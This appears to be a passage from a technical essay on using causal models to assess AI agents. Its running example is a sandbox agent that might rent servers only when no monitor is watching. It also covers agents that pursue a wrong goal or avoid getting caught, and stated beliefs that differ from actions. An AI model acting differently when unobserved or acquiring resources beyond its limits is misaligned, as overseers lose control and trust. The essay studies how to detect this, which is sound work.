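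The objection changes little for most safety claims, because they concern future deployments and are on rung two. It matters more after an incident. A company that finds an unexplained cloud bill may want to know whether the agent would have run it up even if the monitor had been working. That question can't be answered with average rates because it is about one past event, and refusing to ask it doesn't help whoever has to assign responsibility.

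Data do bear on rung three, and the objection also goes too far if it implies otherwise. The coin-toss trial refutes the claim that most of the runs that behaved would have acquired computing power if unmonitored, because the share can't exceed 33%. That limit requires no assumption about how the outcomes are related. But the trial can't determine where in the range the share falls. Wu and Wang accept that the assumptions needed for a single figure can't be tested with the observed data, and recommend that researchers often aim for a range instead. Dawid's criticism applies to a report that gives 22% without mentioning the monotonicity assumption.

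Yang and Bareinboim treat testability as a matter of degree. Counterfactual randomization can measure some rung-three quantities, such as the effect of removing the monitor from runs that the operator meant to monitor, but not others, such as the share of runs that would acquire only when unmonitored. They define two new classes of graphical model between rungs two and three, which contain only assumptions that such experiments could test. Models higher in the hierarchy can answer more questions, but their assumptions are harder to refute. An assessor can use the hierarchy to choose the weakest model that still answers the question.

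Dawid's objection is strongest for patients, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. An AI system is a program, and models A and B describe programs that respond differently to the same value of U. If an assessor can rerun the system with the same random numbers and the monitor off, the difference between 22% and 33% may become measurable.

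## Predicting choices in a new environment from past behavior

Many safety claims concern an environment where nobody has run the agent yet, so there is no past run to ask about. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict about an agent's choices in such an environment from its behavior elsewhere. Here the agent has its own causal model, whose contents the observer has to guess, whereas the causal models discussed so far were an assessor's models of the agent and its surroundings.

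The theory rests on three assumptions:

- **An internal model.** The agent acts as if it had an SCM of its environment, which includes its decision, the information it receives and a utility Y between 0 and 1. No component of the agent has to look like an SCM, as long as one accounts for its behavior. A *belief* is any probability that follows from this model.
- **Expected utility.** The agent picks the decision that gives the highest average Y according to its internal model.
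- **Grounding.** An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model is right about what would follow from each decision there. For every decision d, the model gives each outcome the same probability after do(d) as it really has.

The observer sees Y and knows the results of every decision in the training environment, including those the agent rarely takes. An agent that always made the same choice wouldn't produce this data, so Bellot and colleagues assume the agent explores first.

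In the training environment, a grounded agent is easy to predict because the observer can work out which decision has the best results. In a new environment, several internal models may fit the old data but have different optimal decisions. The agent is *weakly predictable* there if at least one decision is suboptimal in all of these models, so the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the same decision is the only optimal one in every model. Weak predictability is enough for a safety claim when the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

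### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and Z records blood pressure as 0 or 1. The patients fall into five equally common types, which the data don't distinguish. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at Z = 1.

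The table gives two internal models, named here after the treatment each favors in the new setting. Each pair of answers lists treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Recovers in training? | Model 1, with Z fixed at 1 | Model 0, with Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
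| 4 | 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The models make identical predictions about training, where treatment 1 is better. With Z fixed at 1, an agent with model 1 expects a recovery rate of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An agent with model 0 expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0.

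The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model. To find its limits, start with the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1 in training. Fixing Z at 1 changes nothing for them. All of them recovered with treatment 1 and half did with treatment 0, so they contribute 0.4 and 0.2 to the two recovery rates. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at Z = 1, so the agent may believe that all of them would recover or that none would:

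- treatment 1 has an expected recovery rate between 0.4 and 1.0;
- treatment 0 has an expected recovery rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

The gap in favor of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favor of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. An observer could rule out treatment 0 if the first bound were above zero, or treatment 1 if the second were. Neither is, so the system isn't even weakly predictable. In Model 0, the gap in favor of treatment 1 is exactly −0.4, so no analysis of the same data could raise the first bound.

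### When a decision can be ruled out

Theorem 1 generalizes this calculation. Suppose an intervention fixes Z at z, and the agent sees context c, such as a patient's age. Let E_d stand for averages in the training data under decision d. (This d has nothing to do with the sandbox's D.) The calculation needs three quantities from those data:

- m(d) = E_d[Y | c, z], the average utility in cases with context c and Z = z;
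- p(d), the share of all cases that have context c and Z = z;
- q(d), the share of all cases where Z had some other value.

The lowest and highest expected utilities that the agent could attach to d are

L(d) = m(d) · p(d) / (p(d) + q(d))

H(d) = (m(d) · p(d) + q(d)) / (p(d) + q(d)).

The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if L(d) > H(d\*) for some other decision d, meaning that the worst case for d is better than the best case for d\*. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision's worst case is better than the best case of every other decision.

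The condition is demanding. If the decision affects neither Z nor the context, p and q are the same for every decision, and the condition simplifies to

(m(d) − m(d\*)) · p > q.

The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so the observer can't rule anything out unless Z equaled z in more than half of the training cases. In the medical example, the recovery rates at Z = 1 differ by 0.5, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1.

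This weakens claims about rare opportunities. Suppose an operator plans to issue credentials and turn the monitor off on every run, a combination that never occurred in the original sandbox. Then p = 0 and q = 1, and the agent may expect any outcome from renting servers or from refraining. Even if 10% of training runs had included this combination, the theorem would rule out neither choice.

Varied training helps predict an agent's choices. Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments, where experimenters have fixed different variables. Its bounds are at least as tight as those from the unaltered environment alone. If one of the environments had Z fixed at z, the observer can read the answer off the data.

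The agent may also know that something has changed without knowing how. A developer might tell the medical system that blood pressure has different causes at a new hospital and say no more. By Theorem 3, the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data, so no decision can be ruled out. The agent may believe that the change gives each patient whichever blood pressure makes treatment 1 fail and treatment 0 work. Nobody has seen the same patient at both blood pressure levels, so the data can't contradict this.

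Some information about the change makes a modest difference. Suppose the agent learns that 90% of patients at the new hospital have Z = 1, up from 40%. Theorem 4 then implies that the gap in favor of treatment 1 for those patients is at least about −0.55. For the gap in favor of treatment 0, the theorem gives a lower bound of −1, which rules nothing out. The theorem's bounds aren't always the tightest possible, so the true limit may be higher.

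### Uncertainty about the world and about the agent

An observer in the medical example doesn't know which model describes the patients, and doesn't know which one the agent has. It is easy to run these together because grounding makes the candidates the same in both cases. But they can vary independently:

| True model of the patients | Agent's model | Agent's choice at Z = 1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
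| Model 1 | Model 1 | Treatment 1 | 80% |
| Model 1 | Model 0 | Treatment 0 | 20% |
| Model 0 | Model 1 | Treatment 1 | 40% |
| Model 0 | Model 0 | Treatment 0 | 80% |

In the paper, model 1 is true. A clinical trial with Z fixed at 1 would reveal this and eliminate the last two rows. The observer would then know that treatment 1 is better, but this would help predict the agent's choice only if the agent also learned the result, because an agent trained only on the old data could still have model 0. Conversely, someone who discovered that the agent has model 0 could predict its choice without knowing whether the patients would recover.

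A causal assumption also helps an observer predict an agent's choice only if the agent's model includes it. Suppose the observer is sure that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. The training patients with Z = 1 would then be representative, with recovery rates of 100% under treatment 1 and 50% under treatment 0. The observer could rule out treatment 0 as the agent's choice, but only if the agent's model included the same assumption. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption of this kind to tighten their bounds, and they suppose that somebody could communicate it to the AI.

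*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, uses separate symbols for the true model of the environment and the agent's subjective model, but still assumes that both contain the same variables. Neither paper covers the further uncertainty that would arise if an agent divided the world into different variables than its developers do.

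### Perceived fairness and harm

Some questions about the agent's beliefs remain open even when the environment doesn't change, because they are counterfactual (rung three). For example, Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

**Fairness.** Take people in group z₀, and compare the utility they get from decision d with what they would have got had they belonged to group z₁. In the agent's model, the *counterfactual fairness gap* is

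Υ(d, c) = E[Y_{d,z₁} | z₀, c] − E[Y_d | z₀, c].

A gap of zero in every context counts as intending to be fair. Theorem 5 gives the tight bounds

−E_d[Y | z₀, c] ≤ Υ(d, c) ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z₀, c].

The data determine the second term of the gap but do not constrain the first. If people in group z₀ do well 70% of the time, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behavior alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair by this standard.

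**Harm.** With a yes-or-no utility, decision d harms someone, compared with a baseline decision b, if they do badly under d and would have done well under b. The expected harm Ω is the probability of this combination in the agent's model. Theorem 6 bounds it using results from Tian and Pearl, but the printed formula doesn't fit the definition: if both decisions always succeed, there is no harm, yet the formula gives a lower limit of 1. The bounds that do fit are

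max(0, E_b[Y | c] − E_d[Y | c]) ≤ Ω ≤ min(E_b[Y | c], 1 − E_d[Y | c]).

These bounds have the same form as the earlier ones on the share of runs that acquire computing power only when unmonitored. If the medical system gives treatment 0 and the baseline is treatment 1, the training recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.6 put the perceived harm between 0.2 and 0.6. So an AI's behavior limits what it can believe about the harm it causes, though not by much here.

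### Imperfect knowledge and the wrong goal

An agent's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with *approximate grounding*, which lets the agent's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to a set amount. They also consider an agent that pursues a proxy, such as its own notion of health, instead of the recovery the hospital measures. In their example, a patient who recovers also counts as healthy under the proxy with a probability of at least 90%.

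| Assumption | Lowest gap in favor of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favor of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, correct goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Proxy that agrees on at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

For approximate grounding, the paper gives limits of −0.55 and −0.88, found by randomly sampling nearby distributions. The exact limits are slightly lower. For example, the agent may believe that 30% of patients rather than 40% have Z = 1 and recover with treatment 1, and that 10% rather than 20% have Z = 1 and don't recover with treatment 0. The first gap then falls to 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

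The proxy figures depend on knowing that the two goals are related. Friedl and colleagues point out this limit and study what happens without that knowledge. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in all training conditions. If the goals diverge elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. The original sandbox is ambiguous in this way because a monitor was always watching when the agent had credentials, so an agent that wants to follow the operator's rules and one that wants to avoid getting caught would both refrain.

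*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example of why goals and beliefs both matter. A drone could deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, but even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who sees it land in traffic can't tell from that alone whether its goal or its map was wrong.

### Do language-model agents fit the assumptions?

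Theoretical results give reason to expect that capable agents have something like an internal causal model. Bellot and colleagues cite proofs that agents have one if they can adapt to enough changes in their environment, or if they have rational preferences over interventions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has such a model in its policy, and gives algorithms for extracting it if the goals are known. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with randomness and hidden information.

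These proofs require the agent to be broadly competent. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps. Where an agent falls short, an observer can build a model that fully explains its policy but is wrong about how the environment works.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current agents as fragments spread across prompts, weights, stored memories, tools and controller code. The theory can still apply to such agents, since it only requires them to act *as if* they had one model. Fragmentation becomes a problem when the fragments conflict, for example if a stored note lists credentials as revoked but a tool still accepts them. People don't fit the assumption perfectly either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave all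 their beliefs about interventions on a set of variables. A single causal diagram explained some of the answers, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

Expected utility maximization is probably the less plausible assumption. In *PropensityBench*, changing only the name of a harmful tool made o4-mini much more likely to choose it. A grounded agent that chose tools only for their results would have ignored the name. Language models also choose partly at random, whereas an exact maximizer varies its choice in the same situation only when options are tied. Bellot and colleagues can accommodate some of this by ruling out a decision only when another beats it by a margin, but this makes prediction even harder. They also acknowledge that developers may train an AI never to take certain actions, whatever the expected utility. Such an agent could be more predictable than the theorems allow,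 if it still follows the rule in the new environment.

An observer also can't easily tell which assumption has failed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) examines how much of an agent's lost performance comes from a faulty world model and how much from faulty decision-making. It constructs a family of environments in which the agent's recorded episodes are the same, but the share of the loss caused by the world model ranges from none to all. The world model may even be exactly right about everything the agent has done and wrong only about actions it hasn't tried. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents made poor use of a simulator provided as a tool, so a good model doesn't guarantee good decisions.

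Bellot and colleagues do not use an agent's own statements about what it would do, because an AI's statements may not match its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a partial test of whether an agent's stated beliefs are the ones behind its choices. Suppose a model gives every patient in a large group the same 30% probability of disease, but orders treatment mostly for those who turn out to be ill. Its choices then contain information missing from its stated probability, so if it is choosing rationally, 30% can't be the belief behind them. Passing the test doesn't prove that the stated beliefs are the real ones.

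Training the agent to report its beliefs runs into the same ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. These predictions differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes under some conditions outside training, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent.

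## Rerunning the system and looking inside it

An AI system is a program, so an assessor with access to it can copy it, reset it to an earlier point and run it again. In the sandbox, the assessor could restore the agent to its state at the start of last night's run, add credentials, leave the task and monitor unchanged, and watch what happens. An agent with D = 1 would acquire computing power, which the assessor could not have learned from the logs.

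The sandbox agent has no randomness, but language models usually do. Rerunning a language model with fresh random numbers shows what it might do. To find out what last night's run would have done, the assessor also needs last night's random numbers and must know how the program uses them.

### The network and the sampler

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently described this process as an SCM. Each step has three equations:

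- probabilities := network(text so far)
- next token := sampler(probabilities, U)
- new text := text so far + next token

The *sampler* uses the probabilities and a random number to choose one token. The prompt and the noise U, which takes a new value at each step, are exogenous. The network is deterministic, so all the randomness enters through the sampler.

To get a counterfactual by Pearl's rule, the assessor then changes the prompt or one of the tokens, keeps every value of U, and computes the rest of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow changes to the network's weights and internal activity.

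Many different samplers match the network's probabilities for each token, but they can imply different answers about what a particular run would have done under other conditions.

### Three samplers, three answers

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions in a single draw. It can comply with its instructions, ask for permission to rent servers, or acquire them without asking.

| | Comply | Ask | Acquire |
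|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unmonitored | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In a monitored run, the agent complied. What is the chance that it would have acquired servers if unmonitored?

One common sampler, *inverse transform sampling*, draws U uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides that interval into one stretch per action, each as long as the action's probability, and picks the action whose stretch contains U. The programmer has to choose an order for the actions.

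If the actions are ordered comply, ask, acquire, then the agent's compliance means U was below 0.6. Without a monitor, "comply" covers 0 to 0.4, "ask" covers 0.4 to 0.7 and "acquire" covers 0.7 to 1. No value below 0.6 leads to acquisition, so the chance of acquisition is 0.

In the order **comply–acquire–ask**, U was again below 0.6, but "acquire" covers 0.4 to 0.7 without a monitor. Values of U from 0.4 to 0.6 lead to acquisition, so the chance of acquisition is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

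The **Gumbel-max** sampler draws a separate noise value for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each value to the logarithm of the action's probability and picks the action with the highest total. This is mathematically the same as giving each action a random arrival time, with an arrival rate equal to its probability, and picking the action that arrives first.

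Suppose "comply" won the monitored race at time t, so "ask" and "acquire" would have arrived later. If the noise stays the same and an action's probability changes, its arrival time is multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. Without a monitor, "comply" therefore arrives at 1.5t. "Ask" keeps its original time, which is after t. "Acquire" arrives in a third of its original time, which is after t/3. After t and t/3 respectively, "ask" and "acquire" each arrive at a rate of 0.3.

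The rates in the monitored race add up to 1, so t has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the average of e^(−at) is 1/(1 + a). This gives:

- The chance that "acquire" hasn't arrived by time t is e^(−0.3 × 2t/3) = e^(−0.2t), which averages 5/6. So "acquire" wins before t with probability 1/6.
- The chance that neither rival has arrived by 1.5t is e^(−0.2t) × e^(−0.6 × 0.5t) = e^(−0.5t), which averages 2/3. In that case "comply" wins again.
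- That leaves 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6 for a rival to win between t and 1.5t. "Ask" and "acquire" are equally likely to be the one, at 1/12 each.

The chance of acquisition is 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4.

| Sampler | Would have complied | Would have asked | Would have acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply–ask–acquire | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Comply–acquire–ask | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gumbel-max | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

All three samplers produce the same frequencies as each other, both with a monitor and without one, so experiments with fresh noise can't distinguish them. But the sampler is code, so the assessor can look up which one was running and use it in the calculation, since a calculation with any other sampler would describe a different program.

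The answer was 1/3 only because U was unknown, so storing the noise makes the answer definite. Suppose the sampler used the order comply, acquire, ask. If the log gives U = 0.5, the agent would have acquired servers, and if it gives U = 0.2, the agent would have complied.

### Replaying the noise

Chatzi and colleagues store the random-number generator's state at each step, which is a short list of integers, and regenerate the noise from it when they need it. Storing all the noise itself would take a lot of space, because Gumbel-max draws one value for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

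Reusing the original seed may not be enough. If the assessor changes the 50th token and restarts from there, the seed would supply the noise for the first token, but the replay needs the noise for the 51st. The seed does work if the only change is to the prompt and both runs generate their whole output from the start. In either case, the assessor should first replay the run with nothing changed. If the output differs from the original, the log is missing some of the randomness.

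When nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text by *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. For each token, the algorithm draws a winning total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the network's scores to recover noise that would have produced the observed choice. This is Pearl's abduction step, and it yields a probability, like the 1/4 above, instead of a definite answer. The method assumes that the original sampler was Gumbel-max. This is often true, because PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses Gumbel-max by default for such choices, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

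Replay can also decide between models A and B, which both fit the same coin-toss trial. The system behaved in 900 of 1,000 monitored runs. The assessor can replay those 900 runs with the same noise and the monitor off. Model A predicts about 200 acquisitions in these replays, and model B predicts about 300.

Shared noise also helps with ordinary rung-two comparisons. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave several language models the same noise and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare their scores on standard benchmarks. Shared noise saves samples only when the outcomes are positively correlated. For the 10% and 30% rates, the variance of the difference between a monitored and an unmonitored run is 0.30 with independent noise. With shared noise, it falls to 0.16 under model A, so an assessor would need about half as many pairs of runs. Under model B it rises to 0.36, and the assessor would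 need a fifth more.

### What patients can't do

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) asks which rung-three quantities a physical experiment can sample directly. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states the criterion, the experiment must never need the same mechanism in two conflicting versions.

Suppose the monitor's status goes to both the agent and an alarm system. If the software allows it, an experimenter can send "off" to the agent while still sending "on" to the alarm system. This is possible because the agent and the alarm system each run once, with one input. The experiment can't test the claim "It complied when monitored and would have acquired servers when unmonitored", because that claim depends on the agent's response to both inputs in the same run.

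No trial could measure how the same person would fare both with and without physical activity, so *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats any figure for this as an assumption. But an assessor who has an agent's program and its stored noise can observe both outcomes by running the agent's mechanism twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, study what else becomes identifiable once some counterfactual data are available.

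### Does stability justify a sampler?

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max partly because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose the sampler picked token t, and the probabilities then change from p to q. A stable sampler switches to another token t′ only if t′ has gained relative to t, that is, only if

q(t′)/p(t′) > q(t)/p(t).

Inverse transform sampling can violate this. For example, with the actions ordered comply, ask, acquire, their probabilities might change from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). At U = 0.65, the agent asks under the old probabilities but acquires under the new ones, even though the probability of asking more than doubled and the probability of acquiring rose by only a third.

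Stability doesn't determine a single answer in the original example, however. The ratios there are 2/3 for complying, 1 for asking and 3 for acquiring, so a run that complied may switch to either alternative. All three samplers satisfy the condition for this change and still give 0, 1/3 and 1/4. Stability does lower the maximum from 1/2 to 1/3. Without it, all of the 30% of runs that acquire servers when unmonitored could come from the 60% that complied when monitored. Stability requires the 10% that acquired servers when monitored to still do so when unmonitored, which leaves at most 20% to come from the runs that complied.

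With only two options, stability is the same as monotonicity and gives a single answer, so an agent that chose between acquiring and refraining in one Gumbel-max draw would have to fit model A. But a real run involves many draws, and stability applies to each draw separately, so monotonicity can still fail over the whole run. Chatzi and colleagues add that even the single-draw guarantee can fail when the sampler considers only the most probable tokens, as many samplers do.

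Ravfogel and colleagues offer another argument for Gumbel-max, based on a 1927 model of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But programmers can write samplers that work differently, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their argument an appeal to precedent.

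Other samplers are also stable and can give different counterfactuals. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal argued in 2023 that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that stability sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the choice of a counterfactual assumption as arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

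That describes the problem fairly for patients, but less so for programs, because someone has already chosen the program's sampler. Stability is a good reason to install Gumbel-max before an evaluation, since replays will then stay closer to the original runs. But it doesn't justify using Gumbel-max to analyze a run that used a different sampler.

### Is the random number part of the agent?

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks the whole approach misinterprets language models. Developers intend the sampler to behave like pure chance, which the random-number generator only imitates. Beckers therefore treats each token as a genuinely random variable with the probabilities the network gives. On this view, what the agent did when monitored gives no information about what it would have done when unmonitored, because every token depends on the whole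 prompt, which has changed. To find the counterfactual, one runs the model again on the new prompt. In the three-action example, the answer is 0.3 for any sampler.

This approach works for commercial models whose samplers are secret, and it makes the rung-three question as easy to answer as a rung-one question. Beckers regards stability as an optional bias toward outputs close to the original, useful for some purposes and harmful for others, such as finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output.

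I think Beckers is right about claims about an agent's inclinations. Reordering the list of actions in the sampler's code changes the answer from 0 to 1/3 but doesn't change anything the network learned, so the difference can't come from the agent's character. A developer who reported the 0 as evidence of restraint would mislead people.

But the random-number generator is a real part of the machine, and Beckers accepts that a literal description of the program would be deterministic. If the log includes the random numbers it generated, a replay can show whether a working monitor would have prevented an unexplained cloud bill. Answering "there was a 30% chance anyway" would ignore that evidence.

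### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues tested replay on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one demonstration, Llama had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything to her greed. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for a while, but the name change alone led to a different ending, in which Maeve wished for her lost love to return and he did.

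They then took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token at two different places in each, and regenerated what followed. For both models, replayed text was closer to the original than text generated with fresh noise. Inverse transform sampling, tested on Llama, gave the same pattern, but its replays were less similar to the originals than those from Gumbel-max.

A third experiment shows that replay can reveal a bias that ordinary output doesn't. Llama generated fictional census records for 114 people with incomes. The median income was the same for men and women, so comparing medians showed no bias. When the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

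Ravfogel and colleagues changed the network instead of the text. Using MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, they made one version of GPT2-XL, an older model, that places the Louvre in Rome and another that places koalas in New Zealand. They also tested *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and instruction tuning. For each altered model, they took 500 of the original model's continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences and worked out what the altered model would have written with the same noise.

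A perfectly targeted edit would have changed almost nothing. Even with MEMIT, the most precise method, the counterfactuals differed from the originals by 10–15%, measured by the text changes needed to turn one into the other. Instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. On sentences about the Louvre itself, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome, and the rest still had it in Paris. One that moved it to Rome also changed the founding date from 1308 to 1108 and the founder to a Pope Hadrian.

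These side effects matter when an assessor edits an agent's inclinations to test them. Setting D to 0 in the sandbox model leaves every other equation unchanged, but an edit to a real network meant to remove an interest in acquiring resources might also alter how the agent reads its task or notices the monitor. If the edited agent then refrained, the assessor couldn't be sure that the edit to its inclinations was the reason.

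### Noise outside the program

An agent that rents servers also depends on things the assessor can't rewind, such as network delays and other customers' orders. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent* addresses this problem for an agent that configures a mobile phone network. The phone network's noise wasn't recorded, so a neural network estimates it from what happened, using a simplified simulator. The method then replays the agent with its own recorded noise and runs the simulator with the estimated noise.

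In 100 test cases, this predicted the network's performance better than starting over with fresh noise:

| Method | Average error, data throughput | Average error, delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with estimated network noise | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh run on the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the replay's written report closest to the true counterfactual report in 92 of the 100 cases. The researchers knew the true counterfactual only because their "real" network was a more detailed simulation, which they could rerun with the same seed.

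The paper's method can also produce a set of possible reports, with thresholds tuned to guarantee that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. But the tuning requires past cases where the true counterfactual is known, and these aren't available for an agent on the open internet.

A simulator can reproduce everything visible and still get the hidden noise wrong. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) makes this point about robots. Two models can match on every visible movement but differ on whether friction or a slight shift in position caused a particular failure, and therefore on whether another action would have succeeded. The estimated noise can be a relabeling of the original, as Chen and Du's exogenous isomorphism allows, but it must pair the same episodes across actions as the original does.

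### Long runs

Small differences also accumulate. If removing the monitor has a 1% chance of changing each token, the chance that the first 500 tokens all stay the same is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. After the first change, the stored noise is applied to a different text. The noise that determined whether the model wrote "rent" or "wait" may now determine which of two adjectives it writes. The replay still has a definite result, but that result depends more and more on incidental differences in wording.

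An assessor can reduce this by branching late, such as just before the agent first sees the credentials. The agent's context is then real up to that point, which also gives it less reason to suspect a test. But branching late changes the antecedent from "if there had been no monitor" to "if the monitor had gone off at that moment". From the branching point, the assessor can make one replay with the stored noise and many runs with fresh noise. If the agent acquires servers in the replay but in only 2% of the fresh-noise runs, the acquisition is weak evidence about its general inclinations.

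### From weights to words

Someone with a network's weights knows all its equations and can intervene on any of them. In that respect, the network is a better-known SCM than any in medicine or economics. But its variables are numbers, and the safety claim is about "acquiring resources". Neither inspecting the weights nor replaying the run can establish whether a free trial account counts as a resource, so the assessor has to decide that before classifying the outputs.

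The problem is harder for explanations of *why* the agent refrains. In *causal abstraction*, researchers try to match a network to a simple algorithm, such as "if watched, refrain; otherwise, acquire", by mapping the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. To test the map, they copy the relevant internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Here, copying the activity that stands for "watched" into an unmonitored run should make the agent refrain. The share of correct predictions is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

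A high score can be misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. In its experiments, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, and this accuracy came from the maps, since the networks had learned nothing. Most earlier research avoided this problem by assuming that networks store information in a simple linear form, but that assumption may be false.

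*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one explanation can get a perfect score. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behavior without error, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network with 100% accuracy, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

The explanations "it refrains because it is watched" and "it refrains because the rules forbid renting" might both pass every test on the inputs an assessor tried, yet they imply different behavior for an unmonitored agent whose rules still forbid renting. Having several explanations that fit is harmless if they all give the same verdict on the safety claim, because the answer is then identified even though the explanation isn't. An assessor should therefore look for rival explanations that fit equally well and test the cases where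 their implications differ. It also helps to fix the permitted kind of map in advance and to try the same method on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores 80%, a score of 85% on the real agent is weak evidence about how it makes decisions.
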